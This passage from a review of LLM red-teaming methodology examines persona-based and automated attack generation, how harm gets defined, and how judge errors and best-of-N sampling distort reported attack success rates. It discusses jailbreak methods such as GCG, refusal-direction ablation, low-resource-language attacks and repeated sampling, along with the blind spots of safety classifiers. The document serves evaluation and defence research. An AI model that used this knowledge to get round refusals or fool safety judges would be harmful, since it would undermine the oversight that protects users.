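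Randomly combining the parameters also reveals patterns that a single attack success rate would hide. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another. But the combination of race and gender predicted failures better than their separate effects added together, and the model produced more stereotypes about some groups of non-White women than about White men.

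Such detail takes many conversations. The shop needs 500 if it wants 100 for each of five kinds of insult, and 3,000 if it wants 100 for every combination of those insults with six groups of customers. The STAR conversations averaged 16.4 turns, or about 137,000 turns in total, and two people had to read each conversation. Automated testing avoids most of this labour. Human testers can also keep only a limited number of parameters in mind, and experts may find the instructions restrictive.

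Two teams that use STAR with the same parameters can compare their findings more reliably than two teams whose testers chose their own targets. This works only if both teams also use the same safety policy, and the one in this study was Google's own.

### Personas in place of people

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to bring different users' perspectives into automated testing more cheaply. It adds *personas*, short descriptions of imaginary people, to RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming. A language model rewrites each prompt as one of these people might put it.

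The researchers wrote two expert personas and two ordinary users. They also had a language model invent personas to suit each prompt and score how well each one fitted. The model kept the new persona unless the current one scored higher. They tested nine conditions on six target models, with up to 150 starting prompts. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts and judged the replies. The table gives averages for seven of the conditions, with diversity calculated as 1 minus Self-BLEU.

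| Persona | ASR | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Invented expert personas raised both the attack success rate and diversity. Personas of ordinary users, the people HCI researchers are most concerned about, hardly improved the success rate, and the two fixed ones lowered it. A team that chose personas by attack success rate would therefore drop the yoga instructor and keep the historical revisionist, even if far more of the model's users resembled the yoga instructor.

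Deng and colleagues suggest using the results differently, to check whether a model's safety behaviour stays the same when different people make the same request. They would report the personas that failed to draw harmful replies as well as those that succeeded. If the shop's chatbot is polite to a lawyer but rude to someone who makes the same complaint in broken English, that difference matters more than its average behaviour.

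Personas also change only the prompts. GPT-4o judged every reply regardless of persona, so the method leaves out the kind of matching that made a difference in STAR. The personas can also be stereotyped. One practitioner who tried the system said most of its prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group.

That practitioner was one of 11 who tested an interactive version, in which people write their own personas and edit the resulting prompts. The participants spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using fixed categories and thirty using personas. Ten of the 11 based a persona on themselves. Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as "I" than when writing about someone else.

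Participants who made more edits after the persona's rewrite had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that editing is the more productive strategy. But more edits also mean more attempts, and writing personas leaves less time for attacking. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of personas from that of practice.

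### A literary scholar on the red team

Shoemaker (2025), in *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, argues that literary scholars should take part in interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding the mechanisms behind it. Engineers usually interpret a model to correct it, but Shoemaker thinks interpretation can have other purposes. Shoemaker sees the red team as one place to pursue them, because attacks that use strange language raise the question of whether these systems model language at all.

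Shoemaker's main example is Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins's discovery of "glitch tokens", odd strings in the vocabulary of GPT models that could make the models respond with insults or nonsense when a user typed them. Rumbelow and Watkins traced many of these strings to usernames, computer code and game log files. The leading explanation is that the strings got into the vocabulary but not into the training text, so the models never learned how to respond to them.

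An engineer could just remove the strings, but Shoemaker is more interested in the debate that followed, over whether the distance between two tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) still indicates anything about how similar their meanings are. If it doesn't, researchers need new metaphors for what models do with words, and Shoemaker thinks literary scholars could help find them. The question also matters for exploration, because using embedding distance to compare whole prompts relies on a similar assumption.

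Shoemaker proposes no metric to replace ASR or F1. Critics would instead interpret a failure, and other scholars would assess that interpretation by argument. Each case would take an expert's time, and nobody could use the results to rank two models. Shoemaker also admits that companies could use any finding to patch their products, which would make the critics complicit in work they may object to. The essay does not show that literary scholars would notice things engineers miss, and the debate over glitch tokens started without their involvement.

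## Whether harm can be defined before the search begins

Researchers who treat red teaming as classification need a definition of harm before testing starts, whereas those who treat it as exploration hope to find failures that are not on any existing list.

Researchers who treat red teaming as exploration and those who treat it as classification often mean different things by an unknown failure. Suppose a shop has a rule that its chatbot must not insult customers. If a tester finds that the chatbot insults customers who complain in verse, the prompt is new but the rule already covers the harm. If the chatbot tells a customer that a recalled kettle is safe to use, the harm is new too, and a judge that looks only for insults would pass the reply.

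Automated searches mostly look for new prompts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that a search within six categories of threat found 12 novel attack patterns against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Such results help a developer who already knows what to worry about, but they don't show whether the model also fails in ways outside those categories.

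### Where testers get their categories

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one practitioner (P13) who had 22 categories before testing began and another (P21) who derived six from conversations afterwards. P13 was assessing models against the European Union's AI Act, which may explain the fixed list.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues see a trade-off between fixing categories of harm in advance and drawing them from the data. Fixed categories keep a test in line with its goals, but testers may overlook harms they did not expect. Categories drawn from the data can include those harms, but they are more subjective and less consistent because they depend on how a researcher sorts the conversations.

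Defining harm before testing and drawing categories from the data probably differ less in subjectivity than they seem to. P1's team built a dataset about stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That selection also relied on judgement, even though it came before any testing. Categories drawn from data are at least easy to check, since a second person can sort the same conversations and the team can report the agreement as a kappa.

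Many practitioners take their categories of harm from someone else. P2 and P10 drew harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of test prompts, and P20 used BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm. P19 selected prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool and kept those whose replies Llama Guard flagged. P22 scored replies with an existing classifier and spoke of an "inherited definition of toxicity". All five described red teaming as exploration, and they searched freely for prompts, but they relied on existing datasets or classifiers to define harm.

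*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 53 reused an existing taxonomy, while only five developed their own definition of harm.

Reusing a dataset makes a new method easier to compare with earlier ones, as P16 pointed out, but any gap in the dataset becomes a gap in every study that uses it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners rarely challenged the definitions they inherited. P7 was an exception, and removed 100 copyright prompts from a collection called HarmBench because the labels did not match P7's understanding of copyright.

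### Harms that people contest

A harm is easier to define in advance if people agree about it. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues call a risk *consentive* if people agree on its definition and its danger, so that no one needs context to recognise it. Their examples include revealing private information, leaking training data and writing phishing emails. They call a risk *dissentive* if people may disagree about either. Hate speech is one example, because it has many definitions. Another is answering a question about bombs, which some people would accept in certain contexts because encyclopedias and novels contain similar information.

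Feffer and colleagues describe these as two ends of a spectrum, and some of their own examples fall in between. For instance, a company might want a chatbot to write phishing emails so that it can train its staff to recognise them. Copyright can also be unclear, as P7 and P19 both found it hard to say whether it is illegal for a model to supply a pop song's lyrics on request.

Of the 104 research papers in the survey, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones and 14 with both. The other two fitted none of these groups because they left failure to be defined from scratch. Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers have spent too much effort on output that may be acceptable in some contexts. The counts alone can't establish this, because dissentive risks may be more common in practice, or may need more study because they are contested.

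A single correct label works poorly for harms that people disagree about. Suppose 60% of the shop's customers would feel insulted by "As I explained in my last message". If the shop asks three customers and takes the majority view, the label will be "insult" about 65% of the time, so another three could easily produce the opposite label. If it asks 101, the label will be "insult" about 98% of the time. That label is stable, but a detector that reproduces it perfectly still disagrees with 40% of customers. When a reply leaks a home address, disagreement usually means that someone misread the reply, and asking more people corrects the mistake.

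Researchers can instead keep the spread of opinions. *PluriHarms* (2026) studies how people rate the harmfulness of prompts, including ambiguous ones, and finds that the annotators' traits and the prompts' features both help explain the ratings. Safety models predicted the ratings better when aligned with individual annotators. Weidinger and colleagues likewise treat disagreement between STAR's annotators as information rather than noise.

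Some disagreement about harm may have little to do with values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in the PluriHarms data, prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording received ratings as much as 100 points apart. Annotators who lack the technical knowledge to judge a request may react to how alarming it sounds. A team could reword a request and check whether the same people give it the same rating before treating a disagreement as a difference in values.

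Calculating F1 requires a yes or no for each reply, so a team that keeps the range of opinions must still choose a cutoff. The shop could decide that a reply fails if at least one in ten customers would feel insulted. It can set this cutoff before the search begins, even though its customers will never agree about individual remarks.

### Looking at the output before defining failure

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) combine exploration and classification in one procedure. They argue that red teaming has limited value when testers already have a classifier that recognises failures efficiently, because developers could use it to filter the training data or the model's replies. This goes a little far, because filters miss some harmful text and block some harmless text, and developers who know which prompts trigger a failure can try to fix its cause. But the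 argument explains why the researchers wanted a method that doesn't start with a classifier.

The testers begin with only a rough idea of what failure might look like, and work in three steps:

1. **Explore.** They sample a large number of outputs from the target model. A program represents each output as a list of numbers, groups similar outputs and draws equally from every group, so that common kinds of output don't crowd out rare ones.
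2. **Establish.** People read this varied sample, choose a set of labels that suits it and label the outputs. The testers then train classifiers on the labels.
3. **Exploit.** Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to write prompts that lead the target to produce text the classifiers mark as harmful. The attacker also earns a reward for prompts that differ from the others in the same batch.

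The shop's employees might read 2,000 varied replies and notice that the chatbot invents delivery dates. They would then add the label "false promise" to their existing label "insult", train a classifier on both, and search for prompts that produce either.

Casper and colleagues first tried the procedure on GPT-2-xl, a small and now very old model. They sampled 80,000 sentences from it and used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human annotators. The classifier rated fewer than 1% of these sentences as toxic, compared with 31% of the text the model produced in response to the trained attackers' prompts. When the researchers removed the reward for variety, the attacker produced prompts consisting almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them led to toxic text. The experiment shows that the search works, but because a ready-made classifier provided the labels, it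 doesn't show that people can arrive at a useful definition by reading outputs.

The second experiment did use human labels. The researchers wanted to make GPT-3, a much larger model, produce false statements. They prompted it for interesting facts, filtered out text that did not resemble factual claims, and paid people to label 20,000 of the remaining sentences as true or false according to common knowledge. After exploring the sample, the researchers added a third label, "neither", for opinions, vague remarks and facts that few people know.

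Two people labelled each sentence. They chose the same label for 60.5% of the sentences, and for 11.7% one said true and the other false. When the researchers combined the two labels, 60% of the sentences counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither.

The classifiers trained on these labels marked 30% of the original sample as false, but 74% of the text that the attackers' prompts produced. The attackers had settled on American politics, with frequent mentions of Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia. The sentences people had labelled contained very little about politics, so the search had moved well beyond them.

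### What a ready-made classifier missed

For comparison, Casper and colleagues repeated the attack with classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. These classifiers correctly labelled about three-quarters of the CREAK claims left out of their training.

| Source of the classifier's labels | Original sample marked false | Text under attack marked false | What the attack produced |
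|---|---|---|---|
| People who labelled GPT-3's own output | 30% | 74% | Text on political topics common in misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text with no apparent tendency to be false |

The CREAK version had a clearly higher attack success rate (ASR). But much of the text it elicited from GPT-3 made no claim about the world, so it was neither true nor false. The CREAK classifiers could only label text as true or false, and the attackers learned to elicit text that would be labeled false.

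Adding a third label did not by itself make the classifiers harder to fool. The researchers also had ChatGPT label the 20,000 sentences as true, false or neither, and its labels matched the human ones about 54% of the time. Classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels were as easy to fool as the CREAK ones, although the sentences and label options were the same as in the human version.

The 74% for the human-labelled version also needs caution, because it comes from the classifiers used to train the attackers. These classifiers recognised only 44% of false held-out sentences. If 22% of the original sample was false and the classifiers marked 30% of it as false, only about a third of those labels would have been right (0.44 × 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.32). Casper and colleagues reply that the classifiers' accuracy matters less than whether they give the attacker a useful reward. But the printed examples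 are mostly garbled political fragments, many of which nobody could check. The attackers may have learned to elicit false political statements from GPT-3, or to exploit the classifiers' unreliability on politics.

Reading the sample changed the researchers' labels but not their aim, which from the start was to find false statements. They list as future work the case that matters most to the exploration framing, where testers have no prior notion of failure.

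Sampling also limits what the first step can find. It can reveal a common failure that nobody had named, such as the shop's invented delivery dates, but the people who choose the labels will probably never see one that occurs once in a million outputs.

Testers could reduce both problems by returning to the second step and labelling new texts after each search. If people had labelled a few hundred texts from the CREAK attack, they would have noticed that many were not claims. They might also have recognised the violent text as a different kind of failure. Casper and colleagues ran the steps once in each experiment, whereas Dinan and colleagues collected new labels after every round of attacks.

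### Definitions in the testers' instructions

If definitions narrow a search, testers who receive them should find fewer failures, or different ones. A 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues provides some evidence. One attacking model followed 45 versions of the instructions, making 20,812 valid attempts. Its attack success rate was lower with explicit definitions, but the difference depended on the kind of harm.

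| Harm named in the instructions | ASR with definitions | ASR without definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 15.8% | 19.2% |
| Physical harm | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Psychological harm | 15.5% | 22.6% |
| All three | 15.1% | 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm sets a conceptual boundary that may trigger refusals. They did not vary the definition independently of the rest of the text, so their study can't confirm this. They used instructions from five real exercises as templates, and two of these define harm, one from Meta and one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Meta's instructions also ask testers to avoid openly offensive wording and to keep messages within 30 words, and either restriction could lower the success rate.

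The published averages suggest that the templates also differed a great deal in other ways. The two with examples of harm, from Anthropic and the UK AISI, had an average ASR of 21.7%, and the two with definitions, from Meta and the UK AISI, averaged 15.1%. If each template supplied about a fifth of the attempts, Anthropic's ASR would have been about 13 percentage points higher than Meta's (2 × 21.7 − 2 × 15.1), which is more than three times the gap between instructions with and without definitions.

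Two of the five templates contain definitions, and there are only ten ways to pick two templates from five. Even if those two had the lowest success rates, this would happen by chance one time in ten. The large number of attempts doesn't help, since they all depend on the same five templates. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model, the effect of definitions was not significant (*p* = 0.18) if the analysis allowed for other differences between templates, but highly significant if it didn't.

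The comparison is also less clear because some instructions that the researchers counted as having no definition of the harm did contain one. They used a language model to adapt each template to each harm and gave it the definition every time, and it sometimes copied the definition into the instructions.

One language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every reply from 1 to 10, and scores of 6 or more counted as successes. It judged whether the reply answered the attacker's prompt and broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines, but not whether the reply involved the harm named in the instructions. An attack that moved from physical harm to fraud could still count as a success, so the attack success rate can't show whether definitions kept the attacker within the named harm.

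The ASR doesn't count distinct kinds of failure either, so the instructions with definitions could have found more kinds despite their lower success rate.

The evidence on naming a harm is better than the evidence on defining one, because the researchers varied the named harm separately from the template. They measured its effect in odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Starting from an attack success rate of 17%, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. By this estimate, the choice of which harm to test for affects a team's results almost as much as the choice of which model to test.

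However, this comparison depends on which targets it includes. When Feffer and colleagues added a well-defended proprietary model as a sixth target, the variation between targets rose from 1.31 to about 5.7 on the same scale.

More specific instructions had different effects on different harms. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five original targets, the attack success rate (ASR) for physical harm was 13.9% when the instructions named only that broad area, 5.1% when they named loss of life, and 5.3% when they also named a particular poison. Feffer and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals, since developers guard most heavily against the best-known dangers. For psychological harm across all five targets, the ASR was highest with the most specific instructions, at 22.7%, compared with 20.7% for the broadest.

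### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would measure whether testers who receive definitions of harm miss failures that the definitions leave out. It would need a target model with known flaws, because otherwise nobody can count what the testers missed.

Suppose one group writes definitions of harm for the shop's chatbot. A second group, which hasn't seen them, trains 20 flaws into the chatbot. The chatbot might, for example, praise a competitor when a customer mentions the weather, or give unsafe advice about kettles to anyone who claims to be an electrician. A third group sorts the flaws into those the definitions cover and those they don't. If the split is very uneven, the second group adds more flaws until there are about ten of each.

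The researchers would then assign teams of testers at random to three conditions:

- **Definitions first.** The instructions include the definitions.
- **No definitions.** The instructions are the same, except that a passage of equal length about keeping records replaces the definitions.
- **Definitions after exploration.** The instructions match those in the second condition, but the team spends the first part of its time reading varied replies and writing its own categories.

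Every team would have the same total time and number of queries. The researchers would write all three versions of at least a dozen base texts, so that no single text could produce the result. Teams would report anything they thought the shop would want to know. The researchers would score each team by the number of different planted flaws it described, counting those inside and outside the definitions separately.

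If definitions narrow the search, teams that receive them should find more of the flaws the definitions cover, and fewer of the flaws they don't cover, than teams that work without them. If they find just as many uncovered flaws, defining harm first has little downside. If the third group finds as many covered flaws as the first and as many uncovered flaws as the second, that would support the sequence Casper and colleagues propose.

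The number of teams needed depends on how much their results vary. Suppose the number of outside flaws found has a standard deviation of 1.5 between teams, and a difference of one flaw is worth detecting. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a comparison of two conditions needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × 1.5<sup>2</sup> / 1<sup>2</sup>, or about 36 teams in each. Automated attackers would be cheaper than people, but the results might not apply to people, who can notice that something is wrong without being able to name it.

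The experiment can't be used to determine whether "As I explained in my last message" is an insult. Someone has to decide that in advance, and the results then show only what testers overlook. The planted flaws are also limited to what their inventors can imagine. To check for failures that nobody in the study imagined, the shop could keep every team's report and compare it with customers' complaints from the first months after launch.

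## How the judge shapes the reported success rate

Every automated search contains a classification step. Whether the attacker is a language model rewarded for novelty or a program that fills a grid, something has to sort replies into failures and non-failures before the search can reward, keep or count a prompt. A team can therefore think of its work purely as exploration, never calculate an F1 score, and still publish a success rate that depends on how well a classifier works.

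Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR), 11 measured diversity and nine reported F1. The judge was a trained classifier in 39 papers, a language model in 35 and a list of refusal phrases in 14, and some papers used several kinds. Thirteen papers used human annotators. Twenty-three gave no definition of harm, so the judge's verdicts are sometimes the only evidence of what the researchers meant by success.

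### From errors to a reported rate

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors enter the result. Let *a* be the true success rate, the share of replies that really are failures under the definition the team intends. The judge flags some of these failures, at its true-positive rate (TPR, or recall), and they add TPR × *a* to the reported rate. The other replies, a share of 1 − *a*, are harmless. The judge flags some of them too, at its false-positive rate (FPR), which adds FPR × (1 − *a*). Together:

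expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

For the shop's 1,000 replies, the true attack success rate (*a*) is 0.10, and the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is 0.90 and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.10. The expected reported attack success rate (ASR) is (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.18, so a true rate of 10% appears as 18%.

With the same judge, a chatbot that never insulted anyone would still have a reported ASR of 10%. If the shop retrains its chatbot and halves the insults, from 10% of replies to 5%, the reported ASR falls only from 18% to 14%, a drop of less than a quarter. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 50%, and above that the reported rate is too low rather than too high.

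Rare failures suffer most. If 1% of the replies were insults, the judge would report 10.8%, almost eleven times the true rate.

### Equal systems with unequal scores

These errors don't necessarily prevent a valid comparison of which of two chatbots is safer. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both, and flags harmful replies more readily than harmless ones, the chatbot that fails more often will have the higher expected ASR. But a judge can make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems fail equally often and the judge is equally accurate on both. The TPR and FPR below follow from their other figures.

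| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that B is considerably weaker, and learning the judge's accuracy wouldn't correct the mistake.

Judges have disagreed in this way about real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older Anthropic models. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The same study found that both judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe answers as harmful because of their distinctive style.

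A judge's error rate can also differ between attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies with a word list, a trained classifier and a language model that followed written criteria. An attack using low-resource languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the word list, the highest rate of the eight, and in 2.7% according to the language model, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal phrase, so the word list counted them as successes.

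No single judge was consistently stricter than the others. For the DeepInception attack, the success rate was 0% according to the trained classifier and 37.3% according to the language model. For the low-resource languages, the classifier's rate was 62.7%, far higher than the language model's. Subtracting a fixed correction from every result would therefore not make the judges agree.

### One try and the best of many

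Even with a perfect judge, two success rates aren't comparable if one counts single attempts and the other counts the best of many, as with the two attack methods that had one reply and 392 replies per request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes these rates as ASR@1 and ASR@N, where N is the number of attempts allowed for each request. ASR@1 is the better guide to what happens when someone asks once, while ASR@392 describes what a persistent attacker can get.

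Chouldechova and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of tries from that of the target's settings. They sampled Llama 2 chat models 49 times on each of 100 harmful requests, at each of 49 settings. The one-try attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR, which counts a request as successful if any of its 49 replies is, rose with temperature because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

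The same average success rate can come from very different chances for individual prompts. If 20 of the shop's 100 test prompts always draw an insult and 80 never do, the ASR is 20% whether testers try each prompt once or 49 times. If each of the 100 prompts draws an insult one time in five, the ASR is 20% with one try but almost 100% with 49.

Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack, so a new attack that does no better than repetition is not much of an advance. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each, reported an ASR of 88% for the best method on Llama 2 7B and less than 60% for many others. The ASR for unaltered requests was 31%, but each was tried only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the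 88% are only roughly comparable.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a chatbot never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If one flagged reply is enough for success, 392 tries would produce a reported ASR of 98%. With the shop's judge, which has an FPR of 10%, ten tries would produce a reported ASR of 65%. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If a judge makes the same decision about similar replies, false alarms would accumulate more slowly.

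Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 50 unaltered harmful requests, 100 times each. None of these requests had succeeded in their main test, according to any judge. After 100 replies per request, the ASR was 100% by the word list and 50% by the language-model judge, and the replies included incoherent and unrelated text. If the language-model judge is even roughly right, repeating the requests also exposed a real weakness, because Llama 2 sometimes answered requests that it had refused when asked once.

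*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked flagged replies against 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four models. One attack, Best-of-N, could make up to 10,000 attempts at a request. In one comparison it had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. This correction removes false alarms but does not add back failures the judge missed. For the shop it would give 18% × 0.50 = 9%, slightly below the true 10%.

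The title refers to the finding that four judges did only slightly better than chance on these replies. The annotators labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the judges' accuracy on all replies would be much higher. The result still matters for ASR because flagged replies are the ones that count as successes. By the paper's counts, the annotators labelled only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies as harmful. The percentages printed beside these counts are reversed, but the counts fit the paper's report of fewer replies at each higher level of harm.

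### Eight judges on the same replies

Wan and colleagues used eight judges to score the same 2,080 replies. The replies came from running two attacks (GCG and refusal-direction ablation) on two models (Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Four of the judges were GPT-4o with different instructions. The others were a list of 37 refusal phrases, OpenAI's moderation tool, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from HarmBench, a collection of tests for attacks and defences.

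The first author also labelled the 1,040 replies to GCG, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and found 48 successes. The table gives each judge's errors against those labels, with both models combined. The F1 scores are calculated from the published counts. Llama Guard 3, for example, identified 45 of the 48 successes and wrongly marked 20 other replies as successes, so its F1 is 90 / (90 + 20 + 3) = 0.80.

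| Judge | Missed successes | False alarms | Reported ASR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5% | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, without criteria | 10 | 12 | 4.8% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 6.3% | 0.73 |
| Word matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.71 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, scale from 1 to 5, without criteria | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 0.67 |
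| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.25 |

The annotator's success rate was 4.6%. Among the four judges that don't use GPT-4o, OpenAI Moderation comes closest, at 5.6%, although it has by far the lowest F1. It missed 35 of the 48 successes but added 45 false alarms, so its total is only ten too high. GPT-4o with a scale and no criteria matches the annotator's rate exactly. By the annotator's labels, it missed 16 successes and wrongly flagged 16 other replies, which make up a third of the replies it counted as successes. A reported rate can therefore be correct even when the judge is wrong about many individual replies, and a developer who used the flagged replies to train a safer model would be training it partly on mistakes.

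Overall agreement with the annotator would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI Moderation matched the annotator on 92% of the replies, but a program that never flagged anything would have matched on 95%.

The errors also did not cancel for each model separately. On the 520 Llama-3 replies, the ASR ranged from 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier to 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation. These two judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

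| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The models hardly differed according to the human labels (*p* = 0.66). The gap measured with the HarmBench classifier was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the gap measured with OpenAI Moderation was.

Both gaps come from unequal error rates, as in the example of systems A and B. The HarmBench classifier found 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama-3. Most of the 16 it missed on Llama-3 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 11 harmless replies from Llama-2 and 34 from Llama-3. The word list correctly classified 32 of those 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation is given only the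 reply, not the request, and the mention of bombs apparently triggered the flags.

A judge that gives scores also needs a cutoff. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge without criteria and counted scores of at least 3 out of 5 as successes, the ASR was 4.6%. When they counted only the maximum score, as some papers do, the ASR fell to 1.3%. For another version of GPT-4o, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the cutoff hardly mattered because most scores were near 0 or 10.

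Large differences between attacks remained whichever judge was used. Refusal-direction ablation had a higher success rate than GCG with all eight judges, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. Someone choosing between these two attacks would reach the same conclusion with any of the judges, but their estimate of the gap would depend on which judge they used.

### Errors and different definitions

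Some disagreements between the judges in this experiment are not mistakes. When a request for fake news produced an absurd story about pirates, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, but the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between following a harmful instruction and producing something that could cause harm. Under their own criterion, a reply about weapons or hacking succeeds if it agrees and provides steps, even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news succeeds only if it could plausibly cause harm.

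The F1 scores measure how closely each judge agrees with the labels one person assigned using this criterion. Wan and colleagues treat those labels as a reference point, not as the truth. They note that someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A second annotator might have labeled several of the 48 successes differently, which is enough to change the order of judges with similar scores. Many more labels would have to change for OpenAI Moderation to match the other judges.

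The models are also old (Llama 2 dates from 2023), and newer ones may produce replies that are easier or harder to judge. The error rates probably won't hold for them, but the formula applies to any model and judge.

The requests can also be at fault. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in a published set did not warrant refusal, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered only one of the set's ten requests about political activities a clear breach of OpenAI's policy. A judge that counts any helpful answer as a successful attack will make a model look unsafe for answering acceptable requests.

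### The same judge for everyone

One response to these disagreements is for everyone to use the same judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) set out to do this in *HarmBench* after finding at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier research. They supplied 510 harmful behaviours to test for, written criteria for success, and a classifier based on Llama 2 13B.

They also fixed the maximum length of the target's replies at 512 tokens (pieces of words), because this setting could change the ASR by up to 30%. The effect was large for judges that look for refusal phrases. A longer reply is more likely to contain a listed phrase, and the list Wan and colleagues used includes phrases as ordinary as "is not".

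A search rewarded by a judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors, so Mazeika and colleagues provide a second classifier for use during the search. They forbid researchers to optimise an attack against the classifier that produces the final score. On their labelled examples, the two classifiers made 51 and 41 errors, with 26 in common. The separation helps, but a search could still learn to exploit the shared errors.

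The final classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge and 69.9% for matching refusal phrases. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, it agreed with the annotator on 97% of the replies but missed 21 of the 48 successes.

Fixing the judge and the settings removes some sources of confusion, such as two teams getting different results for attacks on the same model just because one used a more generous word list. But as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, standardisation doesn't make the error rates equal across targets. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was correct on 45% of flagged replies to plain requests from Llama-3.1-8B, and on up to 58% from the larger Gemma-27B.

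### What practitioners say about their judges

Some practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had noticed these problems. P10 found that StrongREJECT could give different scores for the same prompt. P10 thought outright misclassifications were rare, but said that an inconsistent method "cannot be trusted" even if it is accurate. Inconsistency distorts the success rate more when a single flagged reply counts as success, because each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to flag a reply by mistake.

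P10 therefore used three evaluators, hoping they would compensate for one another's weaknesses. This works only if their errors differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human labels.

P19 complained that "we don't have scrutiny of how good these judges are" and wanted researchers to test a judge on the task before relying on it. P19 added that good judges are expensive and human evaluators are hard to recruit. P3 ran a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Companies can also restrict access to their models. P9's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models after the company's systems flagged its red teaming as a breach of the terms of use.

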